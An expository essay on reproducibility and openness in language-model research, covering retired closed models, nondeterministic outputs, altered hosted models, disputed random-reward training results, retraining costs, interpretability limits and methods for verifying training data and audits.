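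*Open AI in the Wild* recommends that developers make their models work with common tools on the day of release and publish test results for compressed versions. This would cost very little compared with training a model, and volunteers could spend more time on things the developers would never have made.

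## Repeating and reproducing research done with language models

Scientists use language models to sort medical records, label political speeches and write software, and many study the models themselves. Someone who doubts a result can try to repeat the experiment on the same model, retrain the model to see whether its properties reappear, or explain why the result occurred. Each approach requires different parts of a model's release.

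| Check | What it requires | Sense of openness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The same weights, inference code, prompts and settings | Reusability |
| Retrain | Training data, training code and a lot of computing power | Transparency, plus the right to reuse the data and code |
| Explain | Weights, to see how the model computes an answer; data and often checkpoints, to trace where a behaviour came from | Transparency, plus extensibility if the test involves further training |

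Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* that different groups define "reproducible" and "replicable" differently, and that their definitions sometimes contradict each other. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, calls a result reproducible if another team gets it using the original team's materials, and replicable if the other team gets it using its own materials.

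### Models that disappear

In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would stop supporting Codex, a closed model for writing code. About a hundred academic papers had used it, according to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. Nobody outside OpenAI had a copy of the model, so researchers could repeat that work only if the company gave them access.

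Arthur Spirling, a political scientist at New York University, made the general case against closed models in *Nature* the following month. According to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, he argued that researchers cannot inspect these models or find out which documents they were trained on, and that the companies can change the training data or their business plans at any time. Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024), in *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*, argue that researchers who use these models should have to justify doing so. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, extend the argument to psychology and call for standard reporting as well as open models.

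Anna Rogers, who studies language models, proposed a narrower rule that nobody should have to compare a new method with a model that is not open and reasonably reproducible. Willison quotes it in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*. Reviewers often demand such comparisons, and the rule protects authors from having to make them, but it does not stop anyone from using a closed model.

Developers now retire models routinely. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for the names of models and found 8,931 uses in 5,242 papers. Commercial closed models accounted for 77.7% of these uses. In 41.6% of all uses, the developer had retired the model before the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 months after releasing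 it, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after the withdrawal. This is partly because publication is slow, and peer review can take up much of the time a model is available.

The true share is probably higher. Wolfrath and colleagues excluded papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", names that don't identify which model the researchers used. GPT-4o, the second most popular model in the sample, also had no announced retirement date when they compiled their list. They used a version of GPT-4o themselves to extract model names from the abstracts.

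OpenAI is due to shut down the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release. At least 170 of the biomedical papers used it. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.5 as a replacement, which may suit a business, but a scientist can't use it to check whether GPT-5 gave the published answers.

Some old experiments may appear to run normally after their model has been shut down. Programmers often request a model by an alias, such as "gpt-5-mini", which points to a particular dated version. In the forum thread *Clarification needed*, a customer asked whether that alias would keep working after the shutdown and which model it would then point to. If OpenAI redirected the alias, an old script would run without an error but return results from a different model.

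### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known evidence that closed models change while keeping the same name. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on several tasks, including deciding whether a number is prime. GPT-4 did much worse on that task in June than in March, and the press asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

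In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had confused behaviour with capability. A model acquires its capabilities in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, whereas developers often change its behaviour by fine-tuning. The first version of the study tested whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers, but all 500 numbers in the test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. It usually listed the possible divisors without trying them. They concluded that GPT-4 was equally bad at the task in both months and that only its guess had changed.

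Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. This seems to answer the objection, because a model that always guessed "prime" would now score only 50%.

But the two teams chose different composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes, each above 30. Chen and colleagues drew random composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called every number with one of those endings composite and everything else prime would get all 500 primes and about 337 of the composites right, or 84% overall. GPT-4 may not have used this shortcut, and Chen and colleagues found its reasoning mostly sound in the eight March answers they read closely, but its score is not evidence that it could test harder numbers.

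Both teams agree that GPT-4's behaviour changed. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June because it had stopped following the instruction to reason step by step. That change is enough to spoil the comparison for someone repeating an experiment, whatever the model can still do. The objection matters more for claims about what a model can or can't do, since a different prompt might have restored the missing ability.

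Chen and colleagues could make this comparison only because OpenAI still offered both versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn the two versions of GPT-3.5, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026).

### What else a closed service hides

Michaelov and colleagues argue that fixed versions would not be enough, because a test of a closed service also covers whatever the operator has built around the model. If the service does well at arithmetic, the model may be good at arithmetic or the service may contain a calculator. Researchers can measure the performance of the whole service, but they can't tell which part produced the result.

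Most closed services also return only text, so researchers can't use them for tests that need word probabilities. In one such test, researchers give a model a story about a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. They then compare the probability the model assigns to "leaves", which would work, with that of "water", which would not. Without the probabilities, they have to ask the model which word makes more sense, but this also tests how well it answers questions. Larger and more heavily fine-tuned models tend to be better at that, so the change may make closed models look better than they are.

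| Purpose of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Find a solution that people can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model performs | Only in principle | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's inner workings | No | Sometimes |

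"Only in principle" means that the developer would first have to offer things that Michaelov and colleagues found no company offers, such as guaranteed access to old versions of its models.

Researchers' own carelessness is at least as big a problem, though. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to include everything needed to repeat the work, but only five could be run. The team repeated the experiments in each up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per paper. It partly reproduced two and failed to reproduce the other three. In the worst case, the original paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly into other languages. In 15 new runs, GPT-4 never translated more than 56% correctly. The paper hadn't stated which version of GPT-4 it used, so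 the team had to guess.

Open weights would have solved only some of these problems. Of the 18 papers that had looked complete, five were affected by retired models, six by missing files and six by unspecified software versions. Of all 85 papers, 35 came with no code or data, and another 15 came with too little to be usable.

### Research that needs a closed model

Some questions are about the closed models themselves. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and its competitors, and a researcher who wants to know whether these products give dangerous medical advice has to test them. A result for Olmo would not answer the question. Michaelov and colleagues accept this, and think researchers who study the effects of AI on society should generally test the systems that people use, provided they explain the choice. Such a finding may not apply to the next version, but if people were relying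 on the version tested, the company can't dismiss the finding because the model has since changed.

A closed model is also acceptable when others can verify its output without it. If a model finds a mathematical proof, mathematicians can check the proof even when the model is no longer available. Routine work can be partly checked in the same way. Someone who uses GPT-5 to label 10,000 speeches can publish the speeches and the labels, and a sceptic can check a few hundred by hand. But without the model, the sceptic can't find out how it would have labelled other speeches.

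Others reply that science already tolerates closed tools. *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* compares commercial language models with the licensed software and online services that economists use. Elephant in the Lab's *The invisible orchestrator* observes that few researchers know exactly how the statistics programs SPSS and Stata do their calculations, but argues that language models are a different kind of problem. The difference is real, because a copy of Stata has a version number and a manual, and always gives the same average for the same column of figures. A scientist can also keep that copy on an old computer for as long as the licence allows, which is not possible with GPT-5.

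In *The benefits of open-source AI*, written for the European Open Source AI Index, Blankvoort (2026) also sees a limited role for closed models but warns against treating a few of them as representative of AI in general. The warning applies to biomedicine, where OpenAI's models alone made up 65.7% of the uses that Wolfrath and colleagues counted.

### Why the same weights give different answers

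Two runs of the same downloaded weights may produce different outputs from the same prompt. The most obvious reason is sampling, which researchers can control by fixing the random-number generator's starting point or setting the temperature to zero. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that outputs can still vary with these controls in place, although in theory they should be identical.

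The cause is rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

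These differences are tiny, and the same token usually still has the highest probability. But when two tokens are almost tied, a small rounding difference can change which one the model chooses. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and one more ingredient, where the model can choose "butter" instead of "eggs". Long answers have more near-ties, so rounding especially affects models that write out pages of reasoning. The 2025 study of rounding found that the accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9% with the number and type of chips and the number of questions processed together.

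The last of these, called the batch size, is hard for customers of a hosted service to control. A server processes many people's requests together, and the number in a batch can affect how the chip divides up its sums. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *Stochastic CHAOS* credits Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this as a main reason hosted models seem unpredictable. In 2025 the company sent the same question to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. It then rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

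Making a language model produce identical results on every run slows it down. Researchers can also calculate with higher numerical precision, which reduces the differences between runs but takes more memory or time. For most studies, running the experiment several times and reporting the spread of results is probably enough, because a conclusion that depends on a single rounding error is unreliable. Exact repetition is more useful for finding software faults or settling an accusation of fraud.

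Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured how much hosted open models vary in practice. The task was to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, most of which the prompt had clearly labelled. Sarkar sent identical requests to eight models on a commercial service and compared each pair of answers by the formula

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which divides the number of items in both lists by the number in either. If one list contains four items and the other contains the same four plus one more, J is 4/5, or 0.8. The models' averages ranged from 0.96 down to 0.39. Only 28% of the combinations of model and prompt gave the same items every time. The larger gpt-oss model averaged 0.39, and the smaller one 0.77 on the same 18 prompts, so a bigger model isn't necessarily a steadier one. Sarkar did not separate rounding from other causes, so the figures show what a customer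 of such a service may encounter, not the effect of rounding alone.

The ranking also varied. When Sarkar repeatedly drew new samples from the same prompts, the worst model stayed last 99% of the time, but the best stayed first only 68% of the time. Within ten weeks, four of the eight models were no longer available on the service. Their weights are public, so others can still run them, but not on the set-up that Sarkar tested.

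### Hosts that alter a model

Researchers without suitable hardware often pay a company to run an open-weight model for them. The company may compress the weights to save money, or alter the model in some other way, without telling users. Michaelov and colleagues, who recommend paying for hosting, are therefore too optimistic in saying that it solves the problem of changing versions.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) offers a way to check. Researchers put the same questions to the host and to their own copy of the weights, and collect two piles of answers, A and B. They then compute

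D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B),

where S is the average similarity between pairs of answers from the piles named. If both piles come from the same model, answers from different piles resemble each other as much as answers from the same pile do, and D is close to zero. To decide whether D is too large to be an accident, they can shuffle the answers between the piles many times and see how often a random division gives so large a value. With about ten answers per question, the test caught a typical alteration roughly three times out of four.

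The study tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them differed from the weights that Meta had released. At the usual false-alarm rate of 5%, chance would explain only one or two of these differences. Two scientists who both report results for "Llama 3.1" may therefore have tested different models. A difference doesn't prove that the host was dishonest, because a fault or an undisclosed setting could also change the answers.

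*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models. One provider's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers statistically distinguishable from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. A provider could pass without selling the real model, because the test covers only the questions asked.

The test is more useful for open-weight models, since anyone with the hardware can produce the reference answers from the published weights. For a closed model, the reference answers have to come from the developer's own service, which may have changed.

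### Mathematics scores from random rewards

A strange result from 2025 shows that a finding can be hard to explain even when everyone can repeat it. Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to solve mathematics problems. Usually, the model writes several answers to each problem and a program rewards the correct ones. Shao and colleagues also tried giving rewards at random.

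Random rewards should have taught the model nothing. A common training rule adjusts the model in proportion to

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄,

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i and r̄ is the average reward for all the answers to the same problem. If a coin toss decides each reward, a good answer is as likely to be above the average as a bad one, and over many problems the adjustments should cancel out.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, still rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and even rewarding wrong answers raised it by about 24. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse when trained the same way. Qwen's gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after Alibaba had released the model.

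Shao and colleagues blamed clipping, a part of the training program that limits how far one round of training can push a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% either way. A token that starts at a probability of 5% can rise to 6% or fall to 4%. A token that starts at 90% can fall to its lower limit of 72%, but it can't reach its upper limit, which would be 108%. The program therefore cuts off some of the random penalties for likely tokens but none of the random rewards. Over time, this strengthens whatever the model already tended to do. Qwen2.5-Math tended to reason by writing computer code, which happened to make its answers more accurate, and after training it wrote code more often. Llama and OLMo 2 had no equally helpful tendency to strengthen.

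Another team proposed contamination as the explanation, meaning that the test problems had been in Qwen's training data. The team gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model of similar size reconstructed 3.8%. The team also built a new test that could not have been in any model's training data, and on that test only correct rewards gave stable gains. On this view, random rewards made Qwen more likely to recall answers it had memorised, rather than teaching it mathematics.

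A third group found that clipping had too small an effect to teach a model anything. It saw gains in some models outside the Qwen family too, and attributed the gains to the strength of the starting model.

Alibaba released the model's weights, which let many teams rerun and vary the experiment. But it did not release the training data, so nobody could search it for the 500 problems. The reconstruction test is good evidence that Qwen had seen many of them, because a model is unlikely to guess the second half of a problem word for word. It is weaker evidence about why the scores rose, because a model that had memorised a problem could still have improved for another reason, such as learning to format its answers as the grading program expected.

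*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that experiments differed in whether they told the model to put its final answer in a box, and that Qwen's mathematics models are highly sensitive to such instructions. A model that starts with a low score because of its formatting can gain many points without getting better at mathematics. The paper also argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how concentrated the model's probabilities are, and teach it little about which answers are correct.

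Later researchers examined the models more directly. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) investigated the layers of Qwen models, on the hypothesis that meaningless rewards switch them from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used OLMo 2 because its developer had published checkpoints. When the researchers trained two checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards, one changed more than the other. When they replaced the mathematics problems with random tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt still told the model to solve a mathematics problem. They conclude that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour that the model already has, and that some random updates then reinforce it.

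This makes it more plausible that random rewards can bring out existing abilities, but it doesn't show that they did so in Qwen, whose training was different. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question still open as of October 2026, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations are compatible, so several may be partly right.

A researcher who tests a new training method only on Qwen and sees a 20-point gain on MATH-500 can't conclude that the method works, because random rewards produced a gain about as large. According to the review, any reward can look useful on a test older than the model. Researchers can guard against this by testing on newer problems and with several families of models, including at least one with public training data.

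If Alibaba published the data, a search could show whether the problems were there, but not whether they caused the gain. To find that out, someone would have to remove the problems, retrain the model and repeat the random-reward experiment.

### What it costs to train a model again

Pretraining takes about six operations for each weight and each token. For a model with 32 billion weights and 6 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the larger Olmo 3, that makes

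C ≈ 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations.

An H100 chip can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on this kind of work. One chip would need 2.9 × 10⁹ seconds, or 800,000 hours (about 91 years). A cluster of 1,024 such chips would take 33 days.

The Allen Institute reported that training Olmo 3 on a cluster of that size took 56 days and cost $2.75 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 1.38 million chip-hours, or 1.7 times the estimate. The formula assumes a single uninterrupted pass through the text, whereas the reported figure also includes post-training. Even using the estimate, one pretraining run would cost $1.6 million, more than most university departments could spend on checking someone else's work.

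A single training run may not be enough. Retraining doesn't reproduce the original weights exactly, so researchers have to decide how similar the new model must be to count as a success. To test whether certain documents caused a behaviour, they need one model trained with the documents and one without. They may need several of each, because random differences between runs could look like an effect of the documents. Michaelov and colleagues note that repeated runs from different random starting points support stronger conclusions. Four runs of the 32-billion-weight model would cost about $6.4 million.

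Checkpoints can make this much cheaper. Suppose the suspect documents were all in a late training stage of 100 billion tokens, and the developer had published the checkpoint from just before it. Researchers could repeat only that stage, which takes about 1.9 × 10²² operations, or 13,300 chip-hours, and costs about $27,000 at $2 per chip-hour. They would also need the data and code for that stage.

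The other way to cut the cost is to train a smaller model. Training a model with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens takes about 830 chip-hours and costs less than $1,700, so a university team could afford dozens of runs. But small models lack many of the abilities of large ones, so removing a set of documents might affect a model with 32 billion weights even if it makes no difference to a small one.

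## What stays hidden when everything has been published

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell gave three reasons why people often can't tell how an algorithm reaches its results. The owner may keep the algorithm secret, or people may lack the training to read code. The third reason is that machine learning on a huge amount of data produces a program that works through numbers nobody chose, and these rarely correspond to steps a person would recognise as reasoning.

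A fully open release removes secrecy, but not the other obstacles to understanding a model. If a hospital wanted to use Olmo 3 to mark urgent messages from patients, its managers could download every published part and still be unable to read the training code. Because the code is public, they could hire a specialist to read it. But the specialist could study the whole program and still not know why the model had marked one patient's message about chest pain as routine.

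### More text than anyone can read

Olmo 3's pretraining corpus holds about 6 trillion tokens. English text averages roughly three quarters of a word per token, which makes 4.5 trillion words. A person who read 250 words a minute without stopping would need

4.5 × 10¹² / 250 = 1.8 × 10¹⁰ minutes,

or about 34,000 years. A thousand people reading full time, for 1,920 hours a year each, would still need 156 years.

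Smaller models are trained on less text, but still far too much to read. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion weights that the company Gensyn released with its complete pretraining dataset. The dataset has 450.5 billion tokens in 332.2 million documents, which would take about 2,600 years to read. The team combined four public collections and relied mainly on the filters their makers had already applied. It did not remove near-duplicates that appear in two of the collections.

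People therefore inspect training data by searching it or reading a sample. Suppose 250 of the 332.2 million documents give the same dangerously wrong dose for a children's medicine. A search for the medicine's name would find them quickly, but only if somebody thought to look for that medicine. With a random sample of n documents, the chance of missing all 250 is

(1 − f)ⁿ,

where f is their share of the dataset, about 7.5 × 10⁻⁷. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, the hospital would have to draw about 4 million documents, which would take 31 years to read. Sampling works much better for common features. A random thousand documents is enough to estimate the share of advertising to within about three percentage points, however large the dataset is.

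Software can go through every document, but it makes mistakes. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless documents would produce about 3.3 million false alarms in this dataset, and people would have to check those.

### How much do the weights explain?

A model's weights determine the probabilities it assigns after any text, so the hospital can find out how Olmo treats a particular message by running it. Widder, Whittaker and West therefore go too far, taken literally, when they argue in their *Nature* paper that people cannot learn from a model's weights, code and documentation how it will behave in a given context. But nobody can try every message, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ texts of just ten tokens. To predict how the model will treat untested messages, researchers need some general understanding of how it works.

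Interpretability researchers look for this understanding in circuits, sets of a model's parts that together produce a certain behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched for the circuits behind six tasks, including addition, simple logic and science questions, in five downloadable models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the answer. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that ranked in the top 10% in at least half of the examples. They then switched the circuit off and measured how much accuracy the model lost.

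They did this at two levels of detail. The coarser level treats each attention head and each large block of neurons as a single part, and the finer level treats each neuron in those blocks as a separate part.

| | Heads and whole blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is off, compared with another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

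The coarse circuits were stable from one example to the next, but switching off one task's circuit hurt the other tasks about as much as its own. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts. Of these, 14 were whole blocks of neurons, which probably do general work that any task needs. The fine circuits mattered mostly for their own task, but few of their neurons recurred across examples.

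The choice of method also affected the result. When Li and Subramani estimated the contributions in a second way, the coarse circuits that the two methods produced for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, on the measure that Sarkar used to compare lists. That is less than the overlap of 0.56 between the first method's circuits for two different tasks. The experiments identified parts that most of the tasks depend on, but they didn't yield an explanation that was both stable and specific to one task. The hospital would need such an explanation to correct one kind of mistake without causing others.

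*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a model's circuits one prompt at a time instead of averaging over many. One task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The circuits for several languages shared some components, but the signals passing between those components differed by language. An explanation based on English prompts might therefore be wrong for Polish ones.

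Even with a correct circuit diagram, people still have to work out what the parts do. *ADAG* (2026) automates this step. One language model proposes a description for each group of parts, and another scores how well the description fits. This saves a lot of work and would help with the shortage of expertise, but readers then rely on one model's description of another.

Researchers can also build models that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks often contained neurons that matched familiar concepts, with connections that people could follow. But models with more zeros were less capable. The team also found it hard to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero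 weights, far fewer than the 32 billion weights in the larger Olmo 3 model.

The best evidence against Widder and colleagues comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of five tasks. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. A sound procedure is to check the price against each limit separately and answer yes if it is above the lower one and below the upper one. Earlier research had found where a model stores the results of such steps.

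Huang and colleagues then changed the question, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. They copied the stored results from the new question into the model while it processed a familiar question that it had answered correctly. If the model then repeated its answer to the new question, that answer probably came from the sound procedure and was more likely to be right.

On average, this technique improved the prediction score by 13.84% over earlier methods. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for guessing.

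So the weights can reveal something about behaviour in new contexts that code and documentation alone could not. But Huang and colleagues needed tasks with definite right answers, and they had to know at least part of the procedure the model used. They predicted only whether an answer would be correct. The claim in *Nature* still holds for tasks like deciding which messages are urgent, where doctors may disagree and nobody has written down a procedure to look for in the weights. More generally, no inspection of a model can rule out every hidden behaviour.

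### Did this data produce these weights?

All this assumes that a developer has published the data and code it actually used. It might have left out a dataset that it had no right to use, or a set of exam questions that improved the model's scores. Outsiders can't determine this for certain by retraining the model, even if they can afford to. Because of rounding, retraining with the same data and code doesn't reproduce the original weights exactly, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the developer lied.

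Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed that developers hand over a transcript of the training run, containing the data in order, the code and regular checkpoints. A checker picks a few stretches between checkpoints and trains them again. If a stretch starts at weights W₀, the developer reports W at the end and the checker gets Ŵ, the discrepancy is

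‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. If both runs moved the weights a distance of 10 and ended 0.1 apart, the discrepancy is 1%. The checker has to tolerate some discrepancy because of rounding, and a small lie could hide within that tolerance.

Retraining every stretch would take too much computation, so Choi and colleagues added a test that needs less. It relies on the quick learning and forgetting that Chang and colleagues later observed in Olmo. If the developer says it trained the model on certain documents between two checkpoints, the model should be unusually good at predicting them at the second checkpoint. The test can reveal that a developer skipped documents it claimed to have used, but it is much worse at revealing undisclosed documents, because the checker doesn't know what to test for. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that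 an efficient check will almost certainly miss changes to a few documents.

Gensyn tried to eliminate the rounding problem. Its software makes different types of chip add numbers in the same order and draw the same random numbers. It also feeds in the documents in the same order however many machines take part. For every step of training, Gensyn published a hash, a short code that changes if any of the underlying numbers change. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and check whether its hash matches the published one.

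The original run used 48 H100 chips for 27.8 days, so one H100 would need at least 3.7 years to replay it. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to share the work of replaying its 80,957 steps. If volunteers replayed a random 90% of the steps, a single dishonest step would have a one in ten chance of going undetected.

This exactness made training about five times slower. Partly for that reason, OPEN-1B was trained on 400 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for a similar Olmo 2 model. It averaged 50.1 on ten tests, while the Olmo model averaged 61.5. The audit also relies on Gensyn's proprietary library for the calculations, which is awkward for a project meant to replace trust in the developer.

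*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that provides less certainty but requires much less computation. As the model trains, the system writes a signed record containing a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each step. It replays about 1% of the steps at random to check that the declared data and method produce the recorded change. If a developer cheated in k steps, and each had an independent 1% chance of being replayed, the chance that none would be replayed is 0.99ᵏ, or about 37% for 100 steps and under 1% for 500.

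The practical version of Liu and Sharma's system runs on the developer's own machines. Its guarantees hold only if the developer can't tamper with the scrambled program that signs the record.

| Check | Extra cost | What can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues: partial retraining and memory tests | As little as 1.3% of the training computation | Changes to a few documents |
| Donaghy and colleagues: exact replay | Training takes about five times as long | Cheating in a step that nobody replays |
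| Liu and Sharma: signed record with random replays | Up to 19% more training time | Cheating in a small number of steps |

A stronger tool from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. Liu and Sharma consider such proofs too slow for training large models. One system they cite takes up to a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, and OPEN-1B has 160 times as many.

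None of these methods shows whether the declared data is good. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls proof of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data, because widely used datasets often have missing or wrong information about their sources and licences. Donaghy and colleagues overstate what their audit can do when they write that it can make people certain which biases may be present, since it can only make them certain which documents the model was trained on. If 250 of those documents gave the wrong drug dose, the model would still pass every check.

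### From the model to the hospital

Suppose the hospital buys a message-sorting service from a supplier that says it uses Olmo 3. Patients may want to confirm that the supplier is running the Olmo 3 weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check this. The supplier first commits to the weights and the intermediate numbers behind an answer, so that it can't change them later. The checker then follows a random path backwards through the network, from output to input, and tests at each point whether the number there agrees with the weights and the numbers that feed into it.

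That would confirm which model produced an answer, but not how the supplier had prepared the message or what the hospital did with the result. Mistakes at either step could harm a patient even if the model worked exactly as it did in tests. The supplier might cut messages off after 300 words, so that the model never receives a patient's last line about chest pain. Nurses might stop reading messages marked "routine" because they believe the model has checked them for danger, when the supplier only instructed it to sort them by department.

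System safety engineers, who work in aviation and car design, have long studied accidents of this kind. They treat safety as a property of the whole system, including the people in it, because the combination can fail even when every part works as designed. Paris and Rismani apply five lessons from this field to openness, and most of them fit the hospital well. They recommend assessing openness where people use the system and considering the laws and institutions around it. They also warn that developers and users may understand a system differently, as the supplier and the nurses do. An organisation may not control parts it got from others, and openness can fade if nobody has the money or staff to maintain it.

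All the parts of Olmo 3 are public, but the instructions it receives belong to the supplier, and the records of mistakes belong to the hospital. A patient who wants to know why nobody answered her message needs those instructions and records more than the training data.

Paris and Rismani illustrate their lessons with an imaginary example and don't offer a way to measure openness in a real system. Their approach would also be hard to use in a licence or a law. The Allen Institute can decide what to publish about Olmo, but it can't know about every hospital that will use the model or answer for how their nurses work. It seems fairer to ask developers to open the model and the organisations that deploy it to account for the rest.

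### Access without publication

The hospital can't publish its patients' messages, but it could let an auditor read them under a duty of confidentiality, along with the supplier's instructions and the nurses' corrections. The auditor could also rerun the cases that went wrong and interview the staff, and would learn more about this system than anyone could from Olmo's public files.

Supporters of this approach argue that it can also work for closed models. A company could give auditors or vetted researchers the weights, training data and internal test results without publishing any of them. This would protect personal information in the data and avoid an irreversible release of weights that people might misuse. It would also give access to people with the skill to examine the material, which addresses Burrell's second problem better than making the files public does.

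Auditors may not need to see what a developer keeps secret. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes an arrangement in which the developer saves its settings, training data and periodic copies of the weights, but gives the auditor only hashes of them. A computing cluster then runs the auditor's tests on the originals. The auditor learns whether the training run followed the rules without seeing the data, weights or settings, but both sides have to trust the cluster.

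Liu and Sharma's signed record could let outsiders check whether particular test questions were in an open-weight model's training data, even if the developer kept that data private. But like a simple search, it would probably miss a reworded question.

Independence is harder to secure. A company that chooses and pays its auditors can also replace them, so they have a reason not to upset it. If it controls the vetting of researchers, it can favour those whose questions it likes. A small group of approved people may also all overlook the same thing. The Foundation Model Transparency Index found that, so far, few companies give outsiders direct access even to their training data.

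Auditors may also lack the right to publish what they find. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, partly using confidential information from OpenAI. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. The agreement let METR learn more than it otherwise would have, and the approval requirement doesn't show that OpenAI changed the conclusions. But readers can't tell whether anything is missing, and other scientists can't repeat the parts of the work that relied on confidential material.

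Public authorities could reduce these problems by choosing the auditors themselves. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents and evaluate models. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by giving researchers a way to get internal data from large online platforms. Since October 2025, they have been able to apply for it to national regulators rather than to the platforms. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results free of charge. A similar rule for AI companies would largely address the complaints about independence and publication, and partly address the one about selection.

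If researchers had to apply to a regulator for access, they would have to explain in advance what they wanted to study and why. A regulator might have seen little value in training a model on invented news about the government of Mars, or in rewarding it at random for its answers to mathematics problems. Researchers could run these experiments on Olmo and Qwen without persuading anyone because they could download what they needed.
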